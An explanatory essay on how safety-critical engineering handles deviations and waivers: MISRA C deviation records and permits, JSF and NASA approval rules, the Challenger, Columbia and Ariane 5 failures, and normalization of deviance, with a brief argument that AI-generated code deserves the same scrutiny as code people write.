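Some rules exist only to help people read code, such as the rule against names that differ only by a letter "l" and a digit "1", which a compiler never confuses. These rules make little sense for code that people never read. According to MathWorks' *MISRA C:2023 Directives and Rules*, some guidelines change category for automatically generated code, and some go into an extra category called "readability". In the 2025 edition, MISRA moved its guidance on automatically generated code to a separate document.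 In eeNews Europe's *MISRA C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C*, Jill Britton of the toolmaker Perforce describes that guidance as covering code that no human ever reads or modifies.

Code from an AI model differs from code generated by modelling tools, which turn an engineer's diagram into C. A modelling tool normally produces the same code from the same diagram, so a team can test the tool and then rely on it, but an AI model may write a different function each time it is given the same request. MISRA's compliance document takes its examples of generated code from modelling tools, and it dates from 2020, before AI coding assistants were common. *How MISRA C 2025 Is Tackling AI & Rust Challenges* (Rozenau, 2025) presents AI-generated code as one of the challenges that the new edition of MISRA C addresses.

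The reasons for leniency mostly don't apply to AI-written code either. Adopted code gets its own plan because the team can't change it, but a team can edit an AI model's code or ask the model for another version. If people will review and maintain the code, they also need the readability rules. Under MISRA's definitions, code that an AI assistant writes during a project is therefore best treated as the project's own code, with the same categories and approvals. As with a programmer's code, a deviation needs a reason beyond the fact that the AI wrote it that way.

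If AI agents write, review and maintain a company's code and no human normally reads it, the company has some reason to waive the rule about "l" and "1", but much less reason to waive rules that keep the code's behavior predictable. Readability still matters because someone will have to read the code after an accident.

### Buyers, suppliers and their contracts

MISRA forbids deviations made only for the developer's convenience and requires a designated technical authority to approve every deviation. Approvers need to be especially knowledgeable, partly because the protection one guideline gives may depend on another. A deviation that looks harmless can therefore cause a violation somewhere else.

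MISRA allows someone responsible for the delivery schedule to approve a deviation. In its sample deviation record, a software team leader raises the request and the engineering director approves it. An engineering director is often responsible for delivering the product on time. MISRA relies more on the buyer, who receives the deviation records at the end and can reject them.

The contract determines how much the buyer sees before then, and MISRA describes two contrasting kinds of contract. In the permissive kind, the supplier writes its own plan and deviations, and the buyer reviews them at agreed milestones. This gives the supplier more responsibility but postpones the buyer's reviews and makes them bigger. The buyer may then find a deviation unreasonable, and the supplier may have to rewrite code it thought was finished.

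In the restrictive kind, most guidelines become mandatory. Any deviation from the others has to fit a permit that both sides have approved, normally before work begins. This gives the buyer much more control and leaves less room for unreasonable deviations, but the preparation takes diligent work. If the supplier needs a deviation that no permit covers, development may have to wait while it asks the buyer for a new permit.

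MISRA considers both kinds valid. The restrictive contract makes sense for a company's fifth motor controller, when both sides know which exceptions the hardware will need. On a new type of product, they would be guessing, and might write permits for cases that never arise and miss the ones that do. Both contracts also depend on a buyer who knows enough to refuse. An AI company that writes its own safety policy has no such buyer. The check is also weaker under MISRA when the buyer and supplier are departments of the same company.

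### Approval in aviation

Lockheed Martin's *Joint Strike Fighter Air Vehicle C++ Coding Standards* (2005) are the rules for software on the F-35 fighter. They build on MISRA C but categorize rules differently, by the verb in each one. "Should" rules are advisory. "Will" rules are mandatory but don't need verification, because they cover things like naming that don't affect safety and are hard to check. "Shall" rules are mandatory, and a person or tool must verify compliance.

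A programmer needs approval from the software engineering lead to break a "should" rule, and from both the lead and the software product manager to break a "will" or "shall" rule. For "shall" rules only, the programmer must also document the deviation in the file that contains it. Lockheed Martin allows no exceptions to this documentation requirement.

This is stricter than MISRA for minor rules, because even deviating from advice needs someone's approval. It is also quicker than a separate form, because the approvers approve deviations in the tool the team already uses to approve each unit of code. But an approver who signs off a whole unit may not notice that it contains a deviation, or may not consider the deviation separately.

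Some rules include exceptions, and code that fits one needs no approval. For example, a function's complexity score, which counts the independent paths through its code, may not exceed 20 unless the function uses a switch statement to choose among many cases. Similarly, if a team can't reasonably configure a code generator to follow the "should" and "will" rules on style, the generated code is exempt from them, but it must still follow the "shall" rules. Because these exceptions were worked out carefully when the standard was written, nobody has to decide them again under a deadline.

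Both approvers work on the software, and the product manager presumably wants it finished. DO-178C, the guidance that regulators accept for software on civil aircraft, adds a check from outside the development team. It doesn't list coding rules, so each developer adopts a standard, such as one of MISRA's, or writes its own. At the more critical levels, code reviewers must confirm that the code follows the standard and that any deviations are justified. Quality assurance staff, who must be independent of the developers, have to make sure that the project detects, records, evaluates and resolves its deviations, though somebody else may decide whether to allow each one.

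### NASA's technical authorities

NASA goes further and takes the decision away from the project. Its software requirements, NPR 7150.2D, took effect in March 2022 and expire in March 2027. They mostly cover how teams plan, write and test software, rather than what individual lines of code may contain. NASA (2022) sorts software into classes, from Class A for spacecraft that carry people to Class F for business systems, and a table marks with an X the requirements that apply to each class.

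A project that wants relief from one of these requirements must explain why and evaluate the risk. Only the technical authorities named for that requirement can approve the request. The engineering, safety and information-technology authorities all review such changes, and changes to cybersecurity requirements also need a security officer's signature. The project manager can't grant the relief but must formally accept the risk. If the change affects human safety, the people who will face the danger, or their official spokespersons, must also formally agree to it. None of the other systems described here requires the consent of the people at risk.

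A project could escape many requirements without requesting an exception, by putting its software in a lower class or by marking the inconvenient ones "not applicable". The authorities therefore also check that the class fits the official definitions and that each "not applicable" entry is true. This is a sensible precaution for any rule that depends on a classification, because people who fear a refusal may reclassify their work instead of asking.

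| | Minor rules | Binding rules | What nobody can waive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISRA | Advisory: no approval, but the team identifies violations | Required: a designated technical authority, and the buyer if the contract says so | Mandatory guidelines |
| Joint Strike Fighter | "Should": software engineering lead | "Will" and "shall": the lead and the software product manager | Documenting each "shall" deviation in its file |
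| NASA | No X for that class: optional | X: the technical authorities named for the requirement | No such category, but headquarters decides some requests itself |

The safety director at each NASA centre has to make sure that disagreements between a project and its software assurance staff are reported and tracked, and that unresolved ones go to a higher level. Under a companion document, NPR 7120.5, the two sides in a formal dissent write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and take the issue to the next level of management, if necessary as far as NASA's Administrator. The project should normally wait for the answer. Its manager may proceed at risk in the meantime, but the higher levels must know about it. This limits the delay a dissenter can cause, but the decision may come after the work is done.

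### The Columbia investigation

NASA adopted the principle behind this system after the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had damaged the shuttle's wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles many times before, and managers had come to see the strikes as a maintenance problem.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blames NASA's organisation as much as the foam strike for the accident. The Shuttle Program was responsible for its own schedule, costs, safety and technical requirements, and for all waivers to those requirements. A manager who needed to launch on time could therefore help decide which requirements the launch had to meet. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted by Warwick in FlightGlobal.

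The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements and alone could grant waivers to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. It would also decide what counts as an anomaly, which matters because a waiver process doesn't cover events that managers regard as normal. NASA had recorded only some foam strikes as anomalies and left the others out of its problem database, which hid how common the strikes were.

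After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, investigators called for an independent safety office, and NASA created one at headquarters. But safety staff at the centres still got most of their funding from the programs they were supposed to oversee. By 2003, one official at the Johnson Space Center advised the Shuttle Program on safety, represented both the centre and headquarters, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

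Before the Shuttle could fly again, NASA needed at least a detailed plan for an Independent Technical Authority. It set up the authority in the Chief Engineer's office, taking technical requirements out of the Shuttle managers' direct control. According to a status report on SpaceRef, this satisfied the task group that monitored NASA's progress.

NASA later delegated the role to engineers at its centres, some of whom also had duties in the programs. Under NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, an engineer with both roles may have the final say on a waiver only if a second technical authority who has no program duties agrees. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* give the principle as "an individual cannot grade his or her own work".

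### What independence costs

The main evidence for independent approval is a comparison with organisations that had avoided serious accidents. The US Navy's submarine safety program, which started two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, grants few waivers, and its managers need approval from two separate bodies to change a requirement. The Navy's reactor program has a similar division of authority and had operated for 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also reports that rockets that the independent Aerospace Corporation verified for the Air Force failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial rockets.

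These figures don't isolate the effect of independence. The Air Force and commercial companies may have flown different rockets, and the Air Force may have spent more on each launch. The Navy's reactor program also trains relentlessly, keeps its director for at least eight years and seeks out minority opinions, any of which could explain much of its record. The Board chose successful organisations and looked for what they had in common. It did not look for organisations that had independent approvers and failed anyway, though NASA after Challenger is close to being one.

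Rocket failure rates aren't the only reason to keep waiver approval separate from responsibility for the schedule. When an approver is responsible for the schedule, refusing a waiver causes them problems immediately, while the harm from a bad approval may come years later or never. Even an honest person in that position will tend to approve too much. Giving the decision to someone else removes that pressure.

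Requiring an independent approver makes approval slower. In MISRA's sample record, the director signs on 12 April, 29 days after the team leader, even though they work for the same company. The example is invented, but MISRA apparently considered a month plausible. Meanwhile, the programmer either waits or continues with code that may have to change. A process that is too slow also encourages people to avoid it by hiding the violation or deciding that the rule doesn't apply.

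Permits reduce the delay because they let the approver decide common cases in advance. Suppose a project needs 100 deviations, 80 of which fit five familiar situations. The approver can judge a permit for each situation before the project starts, when this delays nobody. During the project, the approver judges the 20 unusual requests from scratch and only has to confirm that the other 80 fit a permit. This takes 25 difficult decisions instead of 100.

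The harder problem is that people outside a project usually know less about it than the people inside. The Board describes the Shuttle's safety staff as having to choose between rubber-stamping the program's decisions and arguing in meetings where the other side almost always had more information. During Columbia's last flight, they were mostly silent. An outsider who can't judge a request will either approve everything, which adds no safety, or refuse things that are safe.

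But the program's own managers had more information and still made the wrong decision. After the launch, engineers asked for pictures of the damaged wing, and managers refused. The engineers then had to prove the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. An independent authority in the same position would have done no better unless it could demand the evidence or insist that the managers prove the shuttle was safe.

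The Navy's reactor program gives safety decisions to the engineers who own the technical requirements, rather than to a separate group of inspectors, so that the people deciding understand the system. NASA now expects its technical authorities for software to be recognised experts or to consult them. Both approaches require skilled people who could otherwise be building the product. A small company may have only one person who understands its motor controller, probably the person who wrote it.

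NASA's arrangement for engineers with two roles is a less demanding compromise. Someone who knows the system makes the case for the waiver, and someone with no stake in the schedule has to agree. It works only if the second person has the time and the data to disagree. A software lead's approval is enough to waive a naming rule. The NASA arrangement is worth the extra work when a wrong approval could kill someone and the people asking for it are under pressure to finish.

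## What a deviation record must say

An approver who may never have seen the code depends on the written record, as does anyone who maintains the code ten years later and may never have met the approver. MISRA asks for five things in the record: the guideline the code violates, the circumstances in which the violation is acceptable, the reason for it, enough background to explain the context and the language issues, and the precautions the team must take, including any risk assessment.

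For the motor controller's timer, the programmer would name the pointer rule in the record and limit the deviation to the code that starts the timer. The programmer would give access to hardware as the reason and explain, as background, why the code needs a fixed address. The precautions might be to keep all such conversions in one file and check each address against the chip's manual. The circumstances need the most careful wording, because a vague entry such as "low-level code" would cover almost anything a programmer wanted to do.

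### Finding every violation

One record can cover many similar violations, as long as reviewers can find them all. MISRA therefore asks for a register of locations. It can be a list of files and line numbers, a description such as "every use of this macro" (a macro is a shorthand that the compiler replaces with longer code), or a tag that programmers write beside each violation. Some violations need two entries, for example when two files declare the same variable differently. Tags move with the code, but line numbers go out of date most easily because adding a line to a file shifts all the numbers below it.

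Bao is an open-source hypervisor, a program that lets several operating systems share one computer. Under its MISRA procedure, programmers tag an offending line with a comment above it that gives the rule number and the record number. The same comment stops the checking tool from reporting the line, so every suppression points to its justification. Programmers can also tag a block of code or a whole file, but the project warns that a tagged block may later contain new violations that the record doesn't cover. Trusted Firmware-M, a project that writes security software for small Arm processors, suppresses only a few rules in its common code and always adds a comment with the justification, according to its *MISRA-C Standard*.

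MISRA also calls for a record when a tool raises a false alarm. Someone has to write down why the tool is wrong and, if possible, get its developer to agree. A technical authority then reviews the explanation, so a programmer can't simply dismiss an inconvenient warning.

### Accepted and rejected reasons

MISRA accepts four reasons for a deviation, three of which concern hardware or adopted code. *Access to hardware* covers operations that standard C syntax can't express, so the programmer has to use a compiler's language extensions. *Adopted code integration* covers violations that appear only when a team combines code from different sources. *Non-compliant adopted code* covers libraries and older programs whose developers never meant to follow MISRA.

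*Code quality* is much broader than the other three. MISRA takes its definition from ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard that divides software quality into eight characteristics, including reliability, security, maintainability and performance. A rule that makes a program safer can also make it slower or harder to maintain. The team may then break the rule only if the program stays safe and secure and is better overall.

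MISRA does not allow deviations for the developer's convenience, or deviations where the code could reasonably be written without breaking the guideline. The team must also have considered how the violation affects other guidelines.

The reasonable-alternative test is useful because the programmer has to show what else the team considered. Convenience is harder to rule out, since "this is easier to maintain" and "I would rather write it this way" can describe the same line of code. Bao's list of acceptable reasons includes making code easier to understand and learn. An approver who gets a request on those grounds should ask for evidence, such as a measurement or a failed attempt to comply.

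### Record D_00102

MISRA's sample deviation record, numbered D_00102, contains this kind of evidence. A vehicle's software keeps running totals of quantities that change over time. At each step it multiplies a 16-bit quantity by a 16-bit time step to get a 32-bit product, which it adds to the total. The simplest way to write the multiplication breaks Rule 10.6:

`prod = qty * time_step;`

Rule 10.6 forbids storing the result of a calculation in a variable wider than the type in which the calculation appears to take place. A programmer who sees a 32-bit variable on the left may assume that the computer multiplies in 32 bits. PVS-Studio points out that on some processors, such as 16-bit microcontrollers, it may not, and the multiplication can then overflow. For example, 300 times 300 would come out as 24,464 instead of 90,000. To comply, the programmer converts the numbers to 32 bits first:

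`prod = (uint32_t) qty * (uint32_t) time_step;`

In MISRA's example, the code that follows the rule is too slow. The processor can multiply two 16-bit numbers in one clock cycle, but when the programmer writes out the conversions, the compiler calls a library routine that takes up to 100 cycles. The team found this with a tool that measures worst-case running times, and the compiler's vendor confirmed in writing that it expects this behavior. E. C. Unwin, the software team leader who raised the request, argues that the delay would make the code miss a 10-microsecond deadline. The vehicle might then fail to meet its legal target for hydrocarbon emissions, at a cost of more than $10 million.

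Unwin also explains why the alternatives are worse. The clock would have to run ten times faster, but the processor allows only four times. A new processor would cost about $250,000 and delay the project. The only other compiler is free, unsupported and of doubtful quality. The team could rewrite the slow library routine, but the compiler's vendor would not support the change.

These details show that the request is about more than convenience, but the argument is missing a step. At 25 MHz, 100 cycles take 4 microseconds, which leaves 6 microseconds before the deadline, and Unwin doesn't explain what takes up that time. Presumably the rest of the calculation does, but an approver should ask.

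The engineering director approved the request for every calculation of this kind in the project, and ten tags, D_00102_1 to D_00102_10, mark the places in the code. The record also cites a deviation permit with five conditions:

1. The result is 32 bits wide, the same as `int`, the compiler's standard integer type.
2. The numbers going into the calculation are 16 bits wide.
3. There are exactly two of them.
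4. The only operation is multiplication.
5. The programmer intends the calculation to happen in the wider type.

To keep the warnings out of the tool's report, the team puts the calculation in a macro that suppresses them. This makes the violations easy to find, but the macro suppresses the warning wherever somebody uses it, even on numbers that aren't 16 bits wide. The comment in the macro mistakenly refers to "R_00102", so a search of the code for D_00102 would miss it. The record's heading lists only Rule 10.6 and omits a second guideline that the macro breaks, an advisory one to use functions rather than macros, though Unwin does explain the choice of a macro.

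### A missing condition

Unwin judges that breaking the rule has no consequences here, and the record requires no extra testing. This judgment rests on the claim that both versions of the code behave identically under the C standard, but they do so only if the product is no larger than 2,147,483,647.

The compliant version converts both numbers to an *unsigned* 32-bit type, which can hold the product of any two 16-bit numbers. In the shorter version, C converts them automatically, on this compiler to a *signed* type, which uses half of its range for negative numbers. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University lists the same kind of multiplication as an example of faulty code. In its example, 45,000 times 50,000 is 2.25 billion, too large for the signed type. SEI's remedy is to write out a conversion, which Unwin wants to avoid. According to GNU's *Basics of Integer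 Overflow*, a program can do anything after such an overflow, and may even misbehave before it.

About 15% of all possible pairs of 16-bit numbers have a product above the limit. The vehicle may never produce such a pair. For example, no product can be too large if the time step never exceeds 32,768. Even if the vehicle did produce one, the processor's multiplication instruction would give the right answer, so tests might never reveal a problem. But a compiler is allowed to assume that the overflow never happens, so a new version could break working code.

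A programmer can meet all five of the permit's conditions and still multiply 45,000 by 50,000. A sixth condition, limiting one of the two numbers to at most 32,768, would have solved this problem.

### Deviation permits

A mistake in a permit matters more than a mistake in a single record, because it carries over to every deviation that cites the permit. But permits save a lot of work. On its forum, MISRA gives the example of a company that uses one family of processors in many products. Each product will probably need deviations to control the chip, and with a permit the company has to work out the justification only once.

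Agreeing on permits before coding starts leaves reviewers more time for unusual requests during the project. It also lets the buyer and the supplier argue about an exception while the design is still easy to change.

Permits can come from MISRA, the buyer or the supplier. MISRA published its first set for MISRA C:2012 in March 2021. Ward (2021), in *MISRA C:2012 permits*, describes the set as particularly helpful for hardware access and automatically generated code. A year earlier, misra-c (2020), in *When will MISRA C:2012 permits be available?*, told a user that any organisation could write its own permits without waiting for MISRA's. Toolmakers publish similar material, such as MathWorks' *Deviations Rationale for MISRA C:2012 Compliance*, which covers rules that code generated by its modelling tools may break and includes samples of that code.

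A permit that is sound in one setting may not be in another. When a user asked whether permits for the 2004 edition would work for the 2012 edition, MISRA recommended writing new ones based on the old. The later edition also covers a newer version of C, in which different operations may have undefined results.

The danger is that citing a permit becomes a way to get automatic approval. In the Bao project, a reviewer checks whether a deviation based on a permit meets the permit's conditions, but doesn't have to check the justification. The managers who normally approve deviations don't have to sign off either. For advisory rules, a tag that points to the permit is enough, although reviewers can still ask for a full record if the code is complicated. This is efficient if the permit is right, but with the permit in MISRA's example, a reviewer could follow the procedure perfectly and still approve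 code that overflows.

MISRA warns that publishing a permit does not make it acceptable in a particular project, and that a deviation based on one needs the same scrutiny as any other. David Ward, who works for the company that publishes the MISRA guidelines, repeated the point to developers of Xen, another open-source hypervisor. In *MISRA 2012 C Permits*, Ward (2021) explained that permits are a basis for deviations and "are not to be seen as pre-written deviations".

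Bao also requires a separate record for each deviation, which makes automatic approval harder because the programmer has to explain point by point how the code meets the permit's conditions. Unwin cites the permit but never gives this explanation. Going through the conditions one at a time gives the programmer and the reviewer a chance to notice something missing, such as a limit on the size of the numbers.

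### The Ariane 5 failure

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996, because a number was too large for the variable meant to hold it. The developers had known that this kind of error was possible and had decided, for stated reasons, not to guard against it. Their decision needed the same kind of record as a deviation from a coding rule, although it wasn't one. *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the inquiry chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, explains both the error and the decision.

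Two identical units, one active and one in reserve, measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, it failed to convert the horizontal bias, a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed, into a 16-bit signed integer because the value exceeded the maximum of 32,767. The specification required a unit to shut down after any error of this kind. The reserve unit shut down first, and the active one followed about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then read the active unit's error data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply and broke apart.

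The developers had analysed every operation that could cause such an error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four but left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected, because protection uses processor time and the project aimed to use at most 80% of the computer's capacity. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Project partners at several contractual levels agreed.

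On Ariane 4, the horizontal bias stayed within its limit. Ariane 5 accelerated harder and followed a different path, so its horizontal speed built up five times faster. The calculation aligned the units before launch and wasn't needed in flight. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could restart quickly if the countdown stopped at the last moment. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence, but the engineers kept the feature, presumably because they were reluctant to change software that worked.

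Lions found no reference to the justification in the source code, so anyone reading the code would have seen that some conversions were protected and others were not, without learning why. The justification was in a large body of project documents, which in effect hid it from outside reviewers, although nobody had intended that. Lockheed Martin's rule for the F-35 requires programmers to document each deviation from a "shall" rule in the file that contains it. Following that rule would have put the explanation where the next reader needed it.

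A better record might not have saved the rocket. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification for the units, and in 1992 the project decided to use simulated units instead of real ones in its full flight simulations. Lions concluded that testing the units on the new trajectory would have exposed the fault. But if the record had limited the decision to flights on which the horizontal bias fits in 16 bits, the people who reused the software would have had a reason to look up the new trajectory. To write that limit down, the original developers would also have had to work out how large the value could get after lift-off, which Lions found they never fully did.

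A review from the University of Bielefeld discusses Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer's argument that another design method and programming language would have avoided the problem. Meyer's method, design by contract, has programmers write such limits into the code as conditions that the program can check. Anyone who reused the code could then have seen the assumption. But a check during the flight would only have detected the error, which the Ariane software did anyway, and the units would still have shut down.

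### Stating what would end a deviation

In both Unwin's request and the Ariane decision, the developers wanted to save processor time with a shortcut that was safe only while certain numbers stayed small. Neither the D_00102 record nor the Ariane code included that limit. Lions recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the code and in its justification documents, and check each one against the restrictions on the equipment's use.

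For deviations, this leads to a simple rule: the record should state each assumption whose failure would end the deviation. MISRA's five contents leave room for such assumptions, under the circumstances and the precautions, but don't ask for them by name. For D_00102, the list might look like this:

| Assumption | What could make it false | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler's standard integer is 32 bits wide | Moving the code to a 16-bit processor | Wrong totals |
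| One of the two numbers never exceeds 32,768 | A longer time step together with a larger quantity | Possible overflow |
| The compiler is slow when the programmer writes out the conversions | A new version of the compiler | No need for the deviation |
| The result is due within 10 microseconds on a 25 MHz processor | A faster processor or a later deadline | Perhaps no need for the deviation |

If either of the first two assumptions fails, the code becomes dangerous, so the team should check them with software where it can. A compiler can confirm the size of its integers at every build, and an analysis tool may be able to prove a limit on the time step. If the compiler or the deadline changes, the code is as safe as before, but the team may no longer have a reason to break the rule. No tool will detect that, so whoever changes the compiler or the processor has to know that the record exists.

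The list can contain only the assumptions that somebody has noticed. Lions recommended bringing in reviewers from outside the project to judge the substance of each argument, rather than to confirm that somebody had made the required checks. An outsider who read D_00102 that way could ask how large the time step can get without knowing much about vehicles.

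## How exceptions pile up and outlast their reasons

Even a well-written record is of little use if nobody rereads it. Organizations assign someone to grant exceptions but often nobody to remove them, so old exceptions stay in force while the conditions that justified them change. The US Space Shuttle is an unusually well-documented example because official investigators examined its waivers after each of its two fatal accidents.

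### The waiver for Challenger's booster joints

Two solid-fuel rocket boosters helped lift the Shuttle off the ground. Each was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings in every joint kept the hot gas inside. The second O-ring was a backup for the first. On 28 January 1986, gas escaped through a joint in Challenger's right booster, and the seven people on board died.

NASA required most Shuttle systems to be fail-safe, meaning that the crew could still end the mission safely after one failure. A part that did not meet this requirement needed a waiver. NASA at first listed the booster joint as having a backup, the second O-ring, even though tests in 1977 had shown that the joint opened slightly under pressure, which could stop that O-ring from sealing. In December 1982, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, accepted this finding and changed the listing.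 The new entry gave the effect of a leak as the loss of the mission, the vehicle and the crew.

NASA kept the joint and approved a waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two officials told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986, that the waiver's purpose was to let that flight go ahead. Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver, denied this and said that people in the program thought of the boosters as one of the "least worrisome" parts of the Shuttle.

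The waiver's text also differed from what its approvers believed. Glynn Lunney, who dealt with it as manager of the Shuttle program, had assumed that both O-rings would work except when small errors in the size of the parts added up. Neither the waiver nor the list of critical items mentioned this. Other paperwork was out of date. Five weeks after the accident, one system for tracking problems still listed the joint as having a backup.

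### Six launches under a waived constraint

In June 1985, Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, took apart a joint between a booster and its exhaust nozzle from an April flight. Hot gas had eroded the first O-ring, which had never sealed, by 0.171 inches and the second by 0.032 inches. Engineers had predicted at most 0.070 inches for the first and 0.004 for the second. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded with a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, that meant no launch until somebody solved the problem or gave good reasons why it would not happen on the next flight.

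Mulloy also had the authority to waive the constraint, and did so for six flights in a row. He told the Presidential Commission that a constraint meant presenting the latest data before each launch and checking that the damage was within past experience. Five of the six flights came back with signs of hot gas at a nozzle joint.

NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the managers of the whole program. According to the Presidential Commission, the senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint or its six waivers, although Mulloy testified that everyone knew about the O-ring problem.

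There is no record of a waiver for Challenger's last flight. In December 1985, Marshall's engineering director wanted to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Brian Russell of Thiokol wrote a memo with 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem, although Thiokol was still looking for a solution. When the Commission's chairman asked why, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said that Marshall had rejected the request, but the staff who ran the tracking system entered the problem as closed on 23 January. Mulloy blamed this mistake for the missing record. The dates don't quite support his explanation, since the main launch review had taken place on 15 January, when the system showed only that Thiokol had asked for closure.

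Mulloy had set the constraint for the nozzle joints, but the joint that failed was between segments. Enforcing the constraint would have kept Challenger on the ground, though partly for the wrong reason. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked why NASA hadn't doubted its prediction for one kind of joint after a similar prediction for the other had proved so bad. Mulloy replied that the cause was a leak test run at too low a pressure, which could miss an O-ring that wasn't sealing. NASA had since doubled the pressure.

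This compensating measure probably made the damage more common. The test blew air through the putty that protected the O-rings, leaving holes that hot gas could pass through. As NASA raised the test pressure for nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage in those joints rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol knew about the holes but accepted them to be sure that the first O-ring could seal, which may have been a reasonable trade. But the Presidential Commission found that the official in charge of Shuttle flights heard only that the higher pressure would reduce or eliminate the erosion.

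### Columbia's 3,233 waivers

NASA purged its waivers after Challenger, but many remained. When Columbia broke up in 2003, the Shuttle had 4,222 critical items whose failure could destroy it and kill the crew. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that 3,233 of them (77%) had waivers. More than 36% of those waivers (over 1,160) had gone ten years without a review.

The 77% is less worrying than it seems, because NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a critical item, and no spacecraft can have a backup for everything. A member of the Board told Time that many of the waivers were legitimate and that every launch would have some. The 36% is more worrying. A ten-year-old waiver may still be justified, but NASA had not checked, even though its parts were aging and its contractors had changed.

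Checking would also have been difficult. The waiver section of NASA's problem database was so awkward that only the most expert users could work with it. In 1988, a committee found few consistent criteria for granting or refusing waivers. It also found that the written justifications were slanted toward proving the design safe and sometimes left out significant evidence against it.

The Board treats the backlog as a sign of poor risk management and does not blame the accident on any one old waiver. A backlog is harmful mainly because it hides the waivers that matter. After a serious engine problem in 1999, an independent team warned that the number of waivers and the way NASA approved them made the accepted risks "invisible" to managers.

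A review after the accident found that many of the waivers were useless. Kelly (2005), in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, reported that NASA cut the total from nearly 6,000 to about 500 in two years. (The 6,000 includes waivers for less critical parts, so it isn't comparable with the Board's 3,233.) Thousands were for parts that no longer flew, systems that had been redesigned, or procedures that were no longer needed. Others were duplicates. Deleting them let managers see which exceptions they were still relying on, though it did not make the Shuttle itself safer.

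### Normalization of deviance

A backlog of old waivers shows that nobody removed them. It doesn't explain why careful engineers kept approving new ones as the damage got worse. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, attributes this to the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually come to see a departure from what they expected as normal. The O-rings are the classic example:

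| When | What engineers found | What NASA then accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | | No hot gas should reach the O-rings |
| November 1981 | 0.053 inches of erosion | The next launch review did not discuss it |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints on one flight | Erosion up to 0.090 inches, because an O-ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory |
| January 1985 | Hot gas past the first O-ring in joints between segments | "Not desirable but acceptable" |
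| April 1985 | A first O-ring in a nozzle joint that never sealed | A launch constraint, which Mulloy waived for each flight |

The process is the same each time. Engineers find something the design did not allow for, identify a likely cause and calculate that some margin remains. Managers approve the next flight, and it returns safely. The damage is now part of what NASA called its experience base, so engineers compare the next damaged O-ring with earlier damaged ones. Damage that is no worse gets only a brief review, while worse damage gets a new analysis, which may extend the limit again. Most of these flights looked ordinary compared with the previous one, even though every one of them had a serious problem by the standards of the original design.

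Vaughan explains why the warnings did not stop this. Some were mixed: a flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, so engineers concluded that they had solved the problem. Others seemed weak because the circumstances were unusual. The damage in January 1985, for example, followed three exceptionally cold nights in Florida, which nobody expected to happen again soon. Other warnings became routine, because once erosion was common, seeing it again suggested that the boosters were behaving as predicted.

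The way NASA was run made all this worse. Because its schedule and budget were tight, NASA stopped flights only for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, and not for problems the Shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior managers also depended on the project's own engineers for information, and that information got shorter at each level of review. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis of the O-rings reached the top review as a one-page chart that didn't mention temperature.

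Most of this happened within the rules. Vaughan looked for misconduct by studying the three most controversial apparent violations, but writes that they turned out to be "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules!" (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). The failure to report the launch constraint did break the rules, at least by the Presidential Commission's account. But an auditor who looked only for broken rules would have missed most of the problem. Following the rules made things worse, because NASA's staff took it as evidence that they had done everything they could to make the flight safe.

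### Is it only obvious afterwards?

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Presidential Commission, called NASA's decisions "a kind of Russian roulette". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that this description is possible only in hindsight. Someone playing Russian roulette knows the next shot may be fatal, whereas NASA's managers looked at one launch at a time and thought the danger was small.

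The same objection applies to normalization of deviance. The Shuttle had anomalies on every mission, and engineers studied and accepted most of them without any disaster. If a program accepts a hundred anomalies and one later destroys a vehicle, all hundred may have gone through the same steps, but investigators study the one that destroyed the vehicle. A manager who knows the process still can't tell from it which of the hundred to worry about.

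Changing a standard after experience is also sometimes right. Engineers start with guesses about how a machine will behave, and some are too cautious. An organisation that treated every departure from the original design as an emergency would never fly, and would waste effort on harmless problems.

Some people did not consider the damage normal. Marshall's engineers had called the joint design unacceptable in the 1970s. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned a vice president in writing that a similar failure in a joint between segments could kill people. These warnings matter to the question of blame. Some people knew a good deal and could not get their managers to act, but an account that stresses gradual drift can make it seem that nobody could have known.

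The two accidents are also weaker evidence for the theory than they seem, because the Board's agreement with Vaughan is not independent confirmation. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history, notes that Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the Columbia report that compares the two accidents.

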